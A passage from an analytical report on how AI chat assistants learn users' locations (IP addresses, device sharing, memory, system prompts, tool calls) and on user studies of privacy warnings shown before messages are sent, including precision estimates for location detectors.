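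No published study appears to have measured how well a language model can infer people's current whereabouts from chat messages. This is a serious gap, because the Turkish tool was mainly meant to stop people from revealing them. Knowing that someone lives in Brazil is of little use to a burglar. It might be useful to an advertiser, but advertisers can often find out a person's country in other ways.

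A model that is good at inferring where someone lives may not be good at inferring where they are now. Residence changes slowly, so a model can combine cues from months of chats, and an occasional holiday has little effect on the result. Most of those chats are too old to help infer the person's current location. If someone from São Paulo is in Lisbon for a week, a long history of Brazilian Portuguese makes the model more likely to place them in Brazil by mistake.

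One sentence can be enough, however. The message about fog and ferries mentions a place ("the Asian side") and a time (this morning), and a current language model would very probably recognise Istanbul. If the model could search the web, it might also check whether the ferries had stopped that day. But this is one invented message with strong cues, so it can't be used to estimate how many real chat messages reveal whereabouts, or how often a model would be wrong about the others.

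Researchers could use existing data to test how well a language model infers location from chat messages. *WildChat* (2024) describes a million conversations that members of the public had with two chatbots, and estimates users' locations from internet addresses recorded with their consent. A researcher could give a model one message at a time, ask where the user was when writing it, and compare the answer with the estimated location. Repeating the test with whole conversations would show how much a single message reveals by comparison.

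The comparison would be imperfect because an internet address gives only an approximate location, and can point to the wrong country if the user has a VPN, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere. Some users' addresses also changed mid-conversation, probably because they had switched networks. A more accurate test would ask volunteers to share their phone's location along with their chats, but this would require them to give up a lot of privacy.

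## Location an assistant gets without the current message

An assistant can get a user's location without the current message, although the argument for chat warnings assumes that the message discloses it. In November 2024, the programmer Willison (2024) typed only the word "weather" into ChatGPT and got a forecast for Half Moon Bay, a small coastal town in California. A tool that checked the word for location cues would have found none, so the location must have come from somewhere else, presumably the internet address of Willison's computer. The forecast then put the town's name into the conversation, where the model could use it in later answers.

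### The internet address

A website needs an internet address to send anything back, so users can't withhold theirs without substituting another, for example with a VPN. Databases link most addresses to a city or region, and providers use that location to answer questions about the weather or nearby shops.

Four company pages describe what each company does with the user's IP address: OpenAI's 2026 help page on web search, Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Duck.ai is a chat service that forwards messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

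| Assistant | Default | What the user can change | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may estimate the user's country, state or city | A VPN may change the estimate | 2026 |
| Gemini | Google always collects a general area, from the internet address, the device, or the home or work address in the user's account | Users can delete stored chats but can't stop the collection | October 2026 |
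| Claude | Anthropic may estimate the city or region for features such as web search, and estimates the country or region for security | Users can turn off the first use but not the second | Undated |
| Duck.ai | DuckDuckGo tells the model's maker the time zone and preferred units, but not the city | Users can choose to add the nearest city | Undated |

Duck.ai's default shows that a chatbot can work without sending the user's city to the model's maker. But even a time zone is a location cue. Only Nepal, for example, is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of Greenwich.

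Google stores the general area with the chat. The area is larger than three square kilometres and contains at least 1,000 users. In a dense city, that could be a circle with a radius of about one kilometre, which is far more exact than the name of the city. Google disconnects human-reviewed chats from the user's account but keeps them, with related data such as location, for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

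### The device's own location

Phones can usually determine their position to within a few metres. On 26 March 2026, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users share that position. Sharing is off by default, but turning it on also turns on precise location, according to the release notes reposted in Devicebase's *A simplified sidebar on mobile* (2026). Phone users may be able to turn off precise location and still share an approximate one.

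Gemini also needs permission to get a precise location from the device. But Google says Gemini may receive a precise location from another Google service, such as Google Maps, even when the user has turned off precise location in the Google app.

Users control location access for Claude's mobile app and browser extension in their device's settings. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my team members’ location?*, an undated page for business customers, says that the company does not currently collect precise location from GPS, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

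The marketing news site PPC Land reported that OpenAI deletes the precise coordinates after ChatGPT uses them for a reply, while the names of nearby places in the reply stay in the chat history. OpenAI's current help page matches the report on place names but is a little less definite about the coordinates. It says ChatGPT doesn't "separately save or store" the precise location, apart from what is in the conversation and its context. Maps stay in the history too, but without the user's exact position.

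Deleting the coordinates therefore protects users less than it seems to. If someone asks for the closest coffee shop and the reply names three on the same street, anyone who later reads the chat can tell roughly where the user was, and the time of the message shows when. Gemini has the same weakness, because Google keeps precise coordinates out of the stored chat but not the places a reply mentions.

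### Saved facts and past chats

An assistant's memory can supply a location that the user typed months ago. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, mostly saved facts when users asked it to. Since 2025, a background process has also picked out useful details from past chats, and OpenAI released a more capable version in June 2026.

In OpenAI's announcement *Dreaming*, a user asks for help finding "something for take-out tonight that's still open". The request names no place, but the reply recommends restaurants in Portola Valley, a California town with fewer than 5,000 residents, and neighbouring Ladera. OpenAI presents this as an improvement, and it is more useful to someone looking for dinner.

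If a user had once written "I'm in Singapore", the older memory might still answer the same request with Singapore restaurants after the trip, because it treated a temporary location as current. The new version updates "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", which improves the recommendations but also turns a passing remark into a dated travel record.

Memory is often on by default. BGR reported in 2025 that saved memories and the use of past chats were on for ChatGPT users outside Europe. Claude's memory reached all users in March 2026 and is also on by default, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, someone plans a conference in a chat, and Claude already has the city when it later prepares the budget in Cowork, its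 tool for office tasks. Gemini can also draw on past chats, depending on the user's eligibility and settings.

Getting an assistant to forget a location can take several steps. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these controls:

| Control in ChatGPT | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less often | The original source |
| Delete a chat | The chat disappears | Any separate memory saved from it |
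| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Past chats that mention the fact, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turn off the use of past chats | OpenAI schedules what it learned from them for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and any saved memories |
| Start an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat | The chat neither uses nor creates memories | Memories available to other chats |

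To remove a home town from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat that first mentioned it, then check other chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The memory summary may not list everything ChatGPT remembers. A temporary chat can use existing memories unless the user chooses otherwise before it starts.

Claude's controls are simpler. Users can pause memory, which keeps what is stored without using it, or reset it, which permanently deletes everything. They can also edit individual entries or turn memory off for one chat. Gemini users can edit a summary of what it remembers, delete the chat that a fact came from, or use a temporary chat. Google deletes saved chats after 18 months by default.

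Assistants built into a web browser can also draw on the page the user is reading. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited ten such browser extensions in *Big Help or Big Brother?*. Four showed signs of profiling users by location, age, gender, wealth and interests. Another collected what users typed into web forms. Such an assistant could learn someone's location from an appointment page they never mention in the chat.

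An assistant's memory makes a warning more useful the first time someone mentions where they live, because that one message can affect many later chats. Once the assistant has stored the town, a warning about the next mention is of little use unless it also explains how to delete the memory.

### How a remembered city gets into a search

OpenAI's help page has an example of a stored location leaving the company. With the steps spelled out, it works like this:

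1. In an earlier chat, a user says that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, and ChatGPT remembers both facts.
2. The user later asks for nearby restaurants they might like.
3. ChatGPT turns this into the search query "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".
4. An outside search company may receive the query.

The request in step 2 contains the word "nearby" but no clue to where the user is. A detector would have to ignore the request or warn about every request for something local. The city in the query comes from memory, so rewording the request wouldn't keep it out.

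Deleting the memory might not help either, because ChatGPT can also get the city from the user's IP address. The user would have to block both sources, and ChatGPT could then no longer identify nearby restaurants.

Many users would probably want this search to include the city. Sending the city passes Nissenbaum's test if the search company uses it only to find restaurants. The user's diet is also useful for the search, but the user may not expect the search company to receive it.

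OpenAI advises users who get local results for the wrong area to include their city, neighbourhood or postal code in the question. A location warning would interrupt users who follow this advice.

### Instructions the provider adds to the prompt

The provider usually adds a system prompt to what the user types, containing instructions and background information that the user normally doesn't see. In 2024, Willison published a screenshot in which another user had got ChatGPT to print some of this information, including the French town of Nanterre, a time zone and an internet address. DuckDuckGo also adds the city to its instructions if a Duck.ai user turns on approximate location.

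A model can repeat such a location even when it has nothing to do with the request. Col and Chan (2026) tested this in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* with prompts such as "Write a metaphor involving time." When the model Qwen3-8B was told the user was in Kiribati, a Pacific island country, it compared time to a tide there.

The study paired 100 open-ended prompts with each of 193 countries, for a planned 19,300 answers per test. The country appeared in a short user profile before the prompt, in the system prompt, or in both. Software counted how many answers contained the country's name, or any word of more than three letters from that name.

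| Model | System prompt | User profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |

When the country was not in the prompt, no model named it in more than 0.04% of its answers. Llama named it in eight of 19,300 answers, compared with 6,121 when both the profile and the system prompt included it. Col and Chan describe this as a 793-fold increase, but the multiple is so large mainly because the starting rate is close to zero. The more informative result is that, with the country supplied in both places, Llama named it in nearly a third of its answers to prompts unrelated to places.

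One of the Llama figures is doubtful. Col and Chan report that 1,714 answers, or 22.3%, named the country from the user profile, but 1,714 is 8.9% of 19,300. Either the count is wrong or this test had fewer answers.

The count probably misses some cases. In one of their examples, Llama's answer mentions Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, which the software would not count unless the answer also named the country. The software also can't detect local slang or customs. It could wrongly count an ordinary word such as "South" as a reference to South Africa, but the near-zero baseline suggests that this was rare.

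The instruction to "avoid being generic" in the system prompt may also have encouraged local references, and a commercial assistant with different instructions might name the country less often. The set-up made a large difference for Claude, which named the country about four times as often when it came from the user profile as when it came from the system prompt.

To check whether the profile had an effect even without a real country, Col and Chan ran a control that replaced the country with the word "Unknown" and counted how often Llama's answers contained that word. The rates were 0.48% with the user profile, 2.23% with the system prompt and 2.86% with both, or 12 to 72 times the baseline. Some answers treated "Unknown" as a place, with phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown".

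They conclude that the profile format affects answers even when the profile contains no location. But the comparison is weak because the baseline is the rate at which answers named a country, not the rate at which they used the word "unknown" without any profile. "Unknown" is also a common word that could easily appear in a story. The control shows that Llama sometimes copies the placeholder as if it were a place name, but not that an empty profile makes it reveal a real location.

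Col and Chan also tried to remove the behavior from Llama and Qwen, the two open models in the test, by training them on examples in which the answer stayed the same whatever the country. The rate barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.6% for Llama and from 12.8% to 12.9% for Qwen.

This matters for privacy when users share what an assistant has written. Someone could ask for a poem about time, post it online, and give readers a clue to their country that wasn't in the request. Readers couldn't be sure, since someone can post a poem that mentions Kiribati without living there. Checking the poem before posting it might catch the clue, which checking the request would miss.

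### Messages an assistant writes to other people

Assistants with memory increasingly write to other people on the user's behalf. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recipients could infer private facts from such messages. For each of ten invented users, the researchers put 27 statements about ordinary things such as work and hobbies in the assistant's memory, then added three that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, religion or financial distress.

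The assistant answered a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking. A second language model read the reply and made as many as three guesses about the sender. The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive fact. To correct for lucky guesses, they repeated each test without the three added statements and subtracted the rate of correct guesses in those repeats.

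| Model | Stated the fact, ordinary instructions | Allowed inference, ordinary instructions | Stated the fact, told to protect privacy | Allowed inference, told to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
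| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

When told to protect privacy, three of the assistants stated the private fact in less than 1% of cases but still let the recipient infer it in 16% to 25%. In one example, an assistant writing for someone with diabetes asks a travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. The request never mentions diabetes but makes it easy to guess.

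Huang and colleagues counted a case as a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact, so these rates are higher than they would be for a single reply.

InferPriv tested health, religion and finances, not location, which could leak in a similar way. For example, an assistant that knows its user commutes by ferry might turn down an evening meeting because it ends after the last boat. But InferPriv's percentages may not carry over to location, since many travel arrangements require a location and the recipient often knows the user's city already. If the user typed only "Answer this email for me", a check of that request would find nothing, even if the reply contained a clear cue to the user's location.

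### Requests to outside tools

Assistants also send requests to tools run by other companies, for example to look up flights or find an address on a map. The company running the tool sees the request but not the chat. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what that company could learn from these requests and the tool's replies.

Researchers created 1,000 fictional users and had an AI agent carry out four tasks for each: travel, health, shopping and career. The agent made 67,950 requests to real tools on 25 servers. Another language model then tried to infer 17 facts about each user from the records of a single task. It was right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% when it guessed without the records.

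This average understates the risk for location because the 17 facts include names, phone numbers, email addresses and government ID numbers, which the model almost never got right. It correctly inferred the user's current location, including both city and country, in 38.4% of cases. Blind guesses would rarely be right, because the researchers drew the users' cities from a list of thousands.

Geocoding services, which convert place names into coordinates, were among the most revealing tools, along with flight search, web search, weather and time services. The agent's requests revealed more than the tools' results. When the model saw only the tools' names and descriptions and the order of the calls, it got 14.53% of the facts right. Adding the contents of the requests raised this to 27.71%, while adding the results instead raised it to 24.54%.

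The risk also grows when one company can link several tasks. Accuracy averaged 24.24% with one server's records and 32.77% with the records of all four tasks. A user might therefore reveal less to a weather service than to a company that handles all of the agent's requests.

The study shows that tool companies can learn a user's location, but it doesn't show where the agent got it. A language model played each user with access to the full profile, so it may often have typed the city into the chat. A warning could have helped in those cases, though the agent would often need the city to complete the task.

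### What a check on typed text cannot see

Whether the typed message is what discloses a user's location depends on who the user wants to hide it from and how exact the location is. The provider usually already has an estimate of the country, and often of the city. Deleting "Istanbul" from a message therefore hides little from the provider, unless the user is on a VPN and the assistant has not stored the city in memory.

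The message about fog and ferries contains more than that. An internet address is unlikely to show which side of the Bosphorus someone is on, and it can't show that they are stuck there. If the user hasn't shared their device's location or mentioned the trip before, the provider may learn this only from the message. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for someone's exact whereabouts than for their home city.

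It is also more plausible for people who later see only the text of a chat, such as lawyers or researchers working with de-identified logs. They can't look up the user's internet address, so they depend more on the user's words. But they can also read the assistant's replies, and a list of restaurants in Portola Valley can reveal a home town that the user didn't type in that chat.

No published study appears to have measured *p*₃, the share of caught messages in which the message was the only route to the location. To measure it, researchers would need to compare what each message reveals with what the provider already has from the connection, the device and memory. The share is probably close to zero when the location is the user's country and the recipient is the provider.

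A browser extension like the Turkish one would check only the draft. It would give no warning when someone asked for take-out, even though the assistant was about to use their remembered home town. It would still warn someone who typed "San Francisco" to an assistant that had stored the city months earlier, even though removing the name would no longer hide the city from the provider.

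## What happens when chat users are warned before sending

A correct warning helps only if the writer changes the message. Yavuz and Abul did not test whether people would, but other researchers have shown users warnings, first on social media and then in chat. Most of their tools looked for explicit details such as names and street addresses, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to a warning than of whether they would rewrite a message that only hints at their location, such as one about fog and ferries.

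### Warnings on Facebook and Reddit

*Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (Krsek, Kabra and colleagues, 2024) describes a field trial of a modified Facebook, published in 2014 by a team led by Yang Wang. The new interface gave people feedback about a post's audience and let them cancel the post within ten seconds. In the six-week trial with 28 participants, the audience reminders helped prevent unintended disclosures without much burden, while people found the delay both useful and annoying. Neither feature analyzed the post's text. An audience reminder would also be less informative to a chat user, because the first recipient is always the same company.

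Krsek and colleagues tested a tool that does read the text. They interviewed 21 Reddit users in the United States, who each brought a post they had privacy concerns about. Each also shared a second post from a throwaway account, or drafted one they had hesitated to publish. A language model marked the words in both posts that disclosed something personal, such as age, health or location. Participants said whether they agreed with each mark and whether they would change the passage.

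The model marked 851 passages. Participants agreed that 58% of them contained a risky disclosure, but chose to change only 15% of all the marked passages. Even when they agreed that a passage was risky, they changed it just 23% of the time. They reported mistakes in only ten of the 357 passages that they accepted as risky but left alone, so bad detection doesn't explain why they kept them. They kept details that the post needed. On a five-point scale, they rated the importance of the accepted passages they kept at 3.7 on average, compared with 2.6 for those they changed. The changed passages scored higher for risk, at 3.6 compared with 2.2.

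The 15% probably understates how many posts a warning would change. It is a share of passages, about 40 per person, and someone who changes only one or two has still edited the post. But a researcher asked these participants about every passage, and people who see the same marks alone, in a hurry to post, might change fewer.

One version of the tool only marked passages, while the other also named the type of disclosure. Participants accepted 46% of the marks without labels and 65% of those with labels. The share of marked passages they changed rose from 12.5% to 16.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also always saw the unlabelled version first, so they had already thought about the posts once before they saw the labels. Labels may help people understand a warning, but these results give little evidence that they lead to many more edits.

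Some of the location marks were accurate but pointless. The model would flag "Tacoma" in a post about a car stolen there, even if the writer was posting in a forum for people in Tacoma. It also missed things participants wanted it to catch, including dates, times and details of particular events. Six of the 21 participants wanted it to consider their earlier posts as well, which would help with weak cues that reveal more in combination.

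Participants liked the tool much more than one would guess from their edits. Krsek and colleagues report that 17 of the 21 would use it or recommend it. Many valued it as a prompt to reconsider. Someone who reconsiders and then keeps a detail has made a more informed choice, but the detail is still disclosed.

### A panel that interrupts sending

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested a warning in conditions close to ordinary chat. Ten computer science students at an American university used an imitation of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4o to sort emails, search contracts and draft messages. The researchers had put names, addresses, Social Security numbers and other personal details into the material. They encouraged the students to treat it as real and didn't tell them the study was about privacy.

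In the first session, which had no warning, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and pasted in most of the sensitive details. One student left out the sender and recipient of some emails, but stopped in later tasks. Another shared nothing sensitive, but only because they barely used the chatbot. None of the ten replaced or disguised any details, or opened the privacy settings.

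The students' behaviour fits the idea that people overlook what they disclose because they are concentrating on the task. Ignorance doesn't explain it well. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, a second paper on the study, reports that all ten had answered a survey about sensitive information and chatbots at least a week earlier, and that each had written that they could protect sensitive information by leaving it out. The survey might even have made them more careful than usual.

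In the second session, one to four days later, the chatbot had a privacy panel. It worked like this:

1. The student presses the send button.
2. Software in the browser checks the message for six kinds of detail: names, email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, Social Security numbers and dates of birth.
3. If it finds any, it holds the message back and lists them in a panel beside the chat.
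4. The student can "retract" a detail (replace it with a label such as "[SSN]"), "fake" it with an invented value, or, for addresses and birth dates, "generalize" it.
5. The student sends the message, with or without changes.

Three students anonymised everything the panel flagged, and five anonymised some of it. The other two sent the flagged details unchanged, though one of them hardly used the chatbot. After seeing the panel at least once, four students also began removing some details themselves before sending.

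The students did much less about details that the panel missed. The researchers had deliberately kept it from searching for some kinds of detail, such as bank account numbers, and the panel included a note that its list might be incomplete. Only one student looked for further details to remove. Four others noticed or suspected further details but did nothing about them. Three students initially thought the panel had already anonymised the details it listed, so a warning can also make people feel safer than they are.

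The figures of eight in ten students changing something and 15% of Reddit passages aren't directly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts passages. The students' task was also easier. They could remove a Social Security number with a click, and it had no bearing on a question about a lease. The Reddit users would have had to reword their own stories, often losing a detail that mattered. Location in a chat can resemble either case. Someone can usually remove the street address from a pasted contract without affecting the answer, but removing the district from a question about pharmacies would make the answer less useful.

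The students' remarks about places show the same conflict. One generalised the addresses in a schedule instead of deleting them, because the chatbot might need them to work out travel times. Another chose not to generalise because several addresses would have become identical. A third wasn't worried about an itinerary full of venue names because the names were public. But an itinerary can also reveal that a particular person will be at a venue on a particular day, which usually isn't public.

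The "generalize" option removed the street and town from an address but kept the state and ZIP code. Anyone can look up the town from the ZIP code, and the average ZIP code covers only about 8,000 people. One student chose this option believing that the remaining details were too general to identify anyone.

The study's design also makes it hard to tell how much of the change the panel caused. Half of the students did one set of tasks first and half did the other, but the panel always came in the second session. By then the students had practised, and the panel made it fairly obvious that the researchers were interested in privacy. The panel clearly made it possible to click the anonymising buttons, but the students might have become more careful in a second session anyway. The study shows what can happen after a warning, but ten participants from one field are too few to estimate how often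 it would happen among chat users in general.

### What the students remembered

At least a week after the second session, the students answered the original survey questions again. All ten mentioned masking individual details, compared with three before the study. Nine described replacing a detail with a label, and seven described using a fake value.

The effect lasted even though participants had used the panel in only one session. However, all ten had mentioned leaving out sensitive information altogether before the study, and only four did afterwards, so some may have replaced one answer with another instead of adding to what they knew. The survey also measured what they could recall, not what they did in their own chats. One student reported checking prompts for private details more often, but the researchers didn't observe this.

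The students' ideas about what counts as sensitive changed little. At first, five described sensitive information as something that can be linked to a person's identity, and only three did afterwards. The panel had a section explaining this, but just two students opened it and one read part of it. The students learned how to mask a detail that software had pointed out. To notice a location cue without help, they would have needed to learn that ordinary words can be revealing, but the panel flagged no such words.

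### Three tools for real chatbots

Other researchers have built warnings for existing chatbots. The main examples are two browser extensions, *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and *Casper* (Chong, Yao and colleagues, 2024), and a pop-up, *CLEAR* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

| Tool | What it detects | What happens next | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescriber | 13 kinds of information, including places, organisations and times | The user chooses a placeholder, a more general phrase or no change | 12 ChatGPT users |
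| Casper | Fixed patterns such as phone numbers, names of people and places, and sensitive topics | Casper replaces names and numbers itself, and asks the user to confirm before sending a sensitive topic | 4,000 synthetic prompts |
| CLEAR | Sensitive data in the message | The user sees extracts from the privacy policy and a description of possible risks | 13 people using ChatGPT and 15 using Gemini in Gmail |

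Rescriber has the most detailed evidence about what users do. Its developers recruited people who already had privacy concerns about ChatGPT and asked them to clean up two prompts, one invented and one of their own. Participants were satisfied with ChatGPT's answer after 49 of 58 attempts. GPT-4o rated most answers to the edited prompts about as good as answers to the originals, but dozens of placeholders in a data table made the content of those answers somewhat worse.

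This gives some support to the premise that users can remove a detail, including a place, without spoiling the request. One participant let Rescriber change "Yonkers, NY" to "a city in NY" and still received recommendations for the region. Another rejected a change from "downtown Troy" to "State Park" because it altered the meaning. But Zhou and colleagues measured how many details people removed, not whether a model could still infer them, and Wang and colleagues later found that Rescriber's edits seldom prevented such inference. In the developers' example, the tool replaces a Manhattan street address with "near Central Park", which hides the building but still reveals the city and the area.

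The study also shows how hard it is for users to judge what a tool has missed. One version of Rescriber used GPT-4o and the other a much smaller model that can run on a laptop. On a set of test prompts, the large model found 88% of the personal details and the small one 63%. Participants removed about twice as many details with the large model, yet their ratings of the two versions didn't differ significantly. When they did notice a miss, they could lose trust in the tool immediately. They minded unnecessary flags much less, though they were volunteers with privacy concerns who used the tool for an hour.

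Casper handles most details without asking the user. It replaces names and other identifiers with stand-ins, sends the altered prompt, and can put the originals back into the answer. This works well for a colleague's name in an email, but poorly for a place the chatbot needs to look up. If Casper replaces "Kadıköy" with another place, the chatbot lists pharmacies there, and restoring the name afterwards doesn't correct the list.

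Casper uses a small language model on the user's computer to check prompts for sensitive topics, such as medical information. Chong and colleagues give the example of someone who feels dizzy and sick in the mornings "at the 10th week". A model can recognise that this is about pregnancy even though the message never mentions it. Casper was right about topics in 89.9% of its test prompts and about identifiers in 98.5%. These tests did not measure how people respond to the warnings. In the prototype, users must also press Control and Enter to have a prompt checked, and they get no warning if they forget. The developers suggest blocking unchecked prompts.

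CLEAR is designed to explain why a disclosure might matter. Chen and colleagues found that it improved people's understanding of privacy risks and of what companies do with their data, and most participants said they would delete or fake the data it flagged. As with the Reddit study, people may act less cautiously alone than they tell a researcher they would.

### Curious about conclusions, wary of their uses

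Whether people want such warnings depends partly on how they feel about what their chats reveal. Monteiro and colleagues showed their 18 ChatGPT users a tool called the Reflective Layer. It extracts facts from a user's messages, draws further conclusions from them, and estimates how sensitive each conclusion is. The user can trace every conclusion back to the messages behind it.

After rating the conclusions, the participants reported feeling much more interested (4.3 out of 5) than afraid or upset (both about 1.7). One compared the tool to a journal. There were exceptions. One participant read a conclusion about coping with caregiving and coursework and was taken aback by how much she had shared with OpenAI.

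Participants were much more comfortable with the platform using the conclusions than with advertisers or outside tools using them. Even the nine who were most concerned about privacy in general gave the platform an average comfort rating of 3.6 out of 5. One explained that they had knowingly traded some privacy for help with writing emails, a trade that did not include advertisers or outside tools.

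Warnings before sending may address a worry that few chat users have. They alert people that they are about to give the platform a fact, but these participants were mostly comfortable with the platform having conclusions about them far more personal than the name of a town. The Reddit users' reluctance to edit is consistent with this, although their posts were public.

On the other reading, people do worry, but about later uses that they can't see while typing. A warning could then help by explaining who else might receive the information, as CLEAR tries to do. The ratings fit this reading better, because participants judged the same conclusions each time and only the recipient and use changed. Someone who is happy for ChatGPT to know their district might think again if they learned that an outside company could receive it.

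But this is awkward to explain just before a user sends a message. A browser extension can't tell whether a particular message will end up in a search query or a lawsuit, or go no further. A general warning about advertisers could also mislead, since OpenAI says that advertisers don't receive users' chats. The students neglected the panel's background section, which suggests that few people would read a long explanation.

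Some of Monteiro's participants wanted a different kind of control. One wanted OpenAI to ask permission each time before sharing a conclusion with a third party, and others wanted to correct mistakes or have the system forget things that mattered only for a single task. Monteiro and colleagues argue that limiting what people type can't fully control what a system infers from the rest, and that users should also be able to accept, restrict or delete those inferences. An expiry date would be especially useful for someone's whereabouts, because a hotel address typed for one evening's plans is of little help to the user a month later.

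Everyone in the study was a regular ChatGPT user, so the results leave out people who avoid chatbots because of privacy worries. The researchers also grouped the conclusions into broad categories such as identity, interests and relationships, and reported no separate ratings for location.

### When the same warning keeps appearing

People tend to stop noticing repeated signals, such as security warnings in web browsers, but the chat studies contain only hints of this. Two of the ten students in the panel study found the repeated interruptions tedious, especially when the panel flagged something they didn't consider sensitive. One complained that it "popped up every time" for names. In the Rescriber study, a participant was sorry to lose the habit of typing, pressing Enter and typing again.

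Neither study lasted long enough to show whether annoyance leads users to ignore the warnings. The students used the panel for 80 minutes at most. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning* calls for longer studies of repeated exposure, and no published study appears to have followed chat users through weeks of such warnings.

Repetition could also help. Four students started removing details before the panel could flag them, and if that habit lasted, they would see fewer warnings over time. Such a habit is more likely with Social Security numbers, which look much the same every time, than with location cues, which can be a mall in one message and a sports team in the next.

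The usual remedy is to interrupt users less. Two students suggested that the panel should remember their choices, and one wanted a single button to anonymise everything. But the student who wanted the button later treated similar details differently from task to task, so a saved choice would sometimes have been wrong. Casper lets users turn off alerts for identifiers and have them replaced silently. Doing the same for places could ruin the answer without the user knowing why. A location warning would also have to avoid too many false alarms, since flags that seemed unnecessary irritated the students most.

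### No test with implicit location cues

No published study appears to have tested a warning about implicit location cues in chat. The students' panel would have let the ferry message through, because the message contains none of the six kinds of detail. Rescriber might flag "the Asian side" as a place, but ferries and fog don't belong to any of its 13 categories. Casper's topic detection could in principle cover location, since users can add their own topics. But it passes only a message's nouns to its model, so it would drop the word "stuck", which shows that the writer is there now.

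The closest thing to a test comes from the Rescriber study, where one participant was surprised that the tool flagged the bookshop Barnes & Noble in their prompt. They then realised that the shop narrowed down where they were, because the prompt also named their area, which had few branches. A good warning about an implicit cue should lead to this kind of realisation, but this happened to only one person, and the tool flagged the shop's name because it was designed to detect organisations.

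It is hard to predict whether people would respond to such warnings more or less than to the ones in these studies. Most writers would learn something new from a warning that "semester" points to Ames, whereas a warning about a Social Security number mainly reminds them of something they know. But the warning about "semester" could also look like a mistake. Of the 356 marks that the Reddit users rejected, 115 made no sense to them, including some on words such as "the" and "him". Without an explanation, a writer can't tell that kind of error from a correct warning about "semester".

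## What a location warning for chat would have to get right

Most chat messages don't disclose a location, so even a detector that rarely flags a harmless message can produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

### How many warnings would be right

Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, follows from three numbers:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / [*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of all messages that disclose a location), *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. *b* × *r* is the share of all messages that disclose a location and trigger a warning, and (1 − *b*) × *f* is the share that trigger a warning without disclosing a location.

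The Twitter tool's recall is 91.6% and its false-alarm rate 13.6%, going by the error counts in its decision tree. Half of the tweets it learned from disclosed a location, but in real use the share is far smaller. Yavuz and Abul cite an estimate by Weidemann that 2.2% of tweets contain location information of this kind. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, 3.8% of messages fell under "location and mobility". With the same error rates, a thousand messages would give these results:

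| | Base rate of 50% (the tool's own tweets) | Base rate of 2.2% | Base rate of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that disclose a location | 500 | 22 | 38 |
| Correct warnings | 458 | 20 | 35 |
| False alarms | 68 | 133 | 131 |
| Precision | 87% | 13% | 21% |

The volunteers who donated their ChatGPT histories had each sent roughly a thousand messages. At a base rate of 3.8%, a typical volunteer would have seen 166 warnings, 131 of them mistaken.

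For half of the warnings to be right at a base rate of 3.8%, the false-alarm rate could be no higher than 0.038 × 0.916 / 0.962, or about 3.6%. That is roughly a quarter of the Twitter tool's rate. For four warnings in five to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

These numbers are only illustrative. They assume that the tool would make errors in chat at the same rates as on the Turkish tweets it was trained on, and that its labels and the two base rates count the same kind of message. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. The harmless tweets were about topics such as politics and football, while harmless chat messages include history essays, holiday plans and other people's emails, which are full of place names. But many chat messages are about code and would rarely set off a warning. The base rate is also uncertain, but even if 10% of messages disclosed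 a location, only 43% of the warnings would be right.

A detector can also raise its precision by catching less. The word-based classifier in Nguyen's thesis missed half of the disclosing tweets but wrongly flagged only 9 of 1,667 others. At those rates and a base rate of 3.8%, a thousand messages would produce about 24 warnings, 19 of them correct. The cost is that 19 other disclosures would go out without a warning. (All of Nguyen's test tweets contained "I" and a place name, so the classifier would probably miss more in messages that contain neither.)

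Rescriber's volunteers minded unnecessary flags less than missed details, but they used the tool only briefly. For a warning that stays on for months, the detector that raises fewer flags seems the better choice.

### Locations the assistant needs

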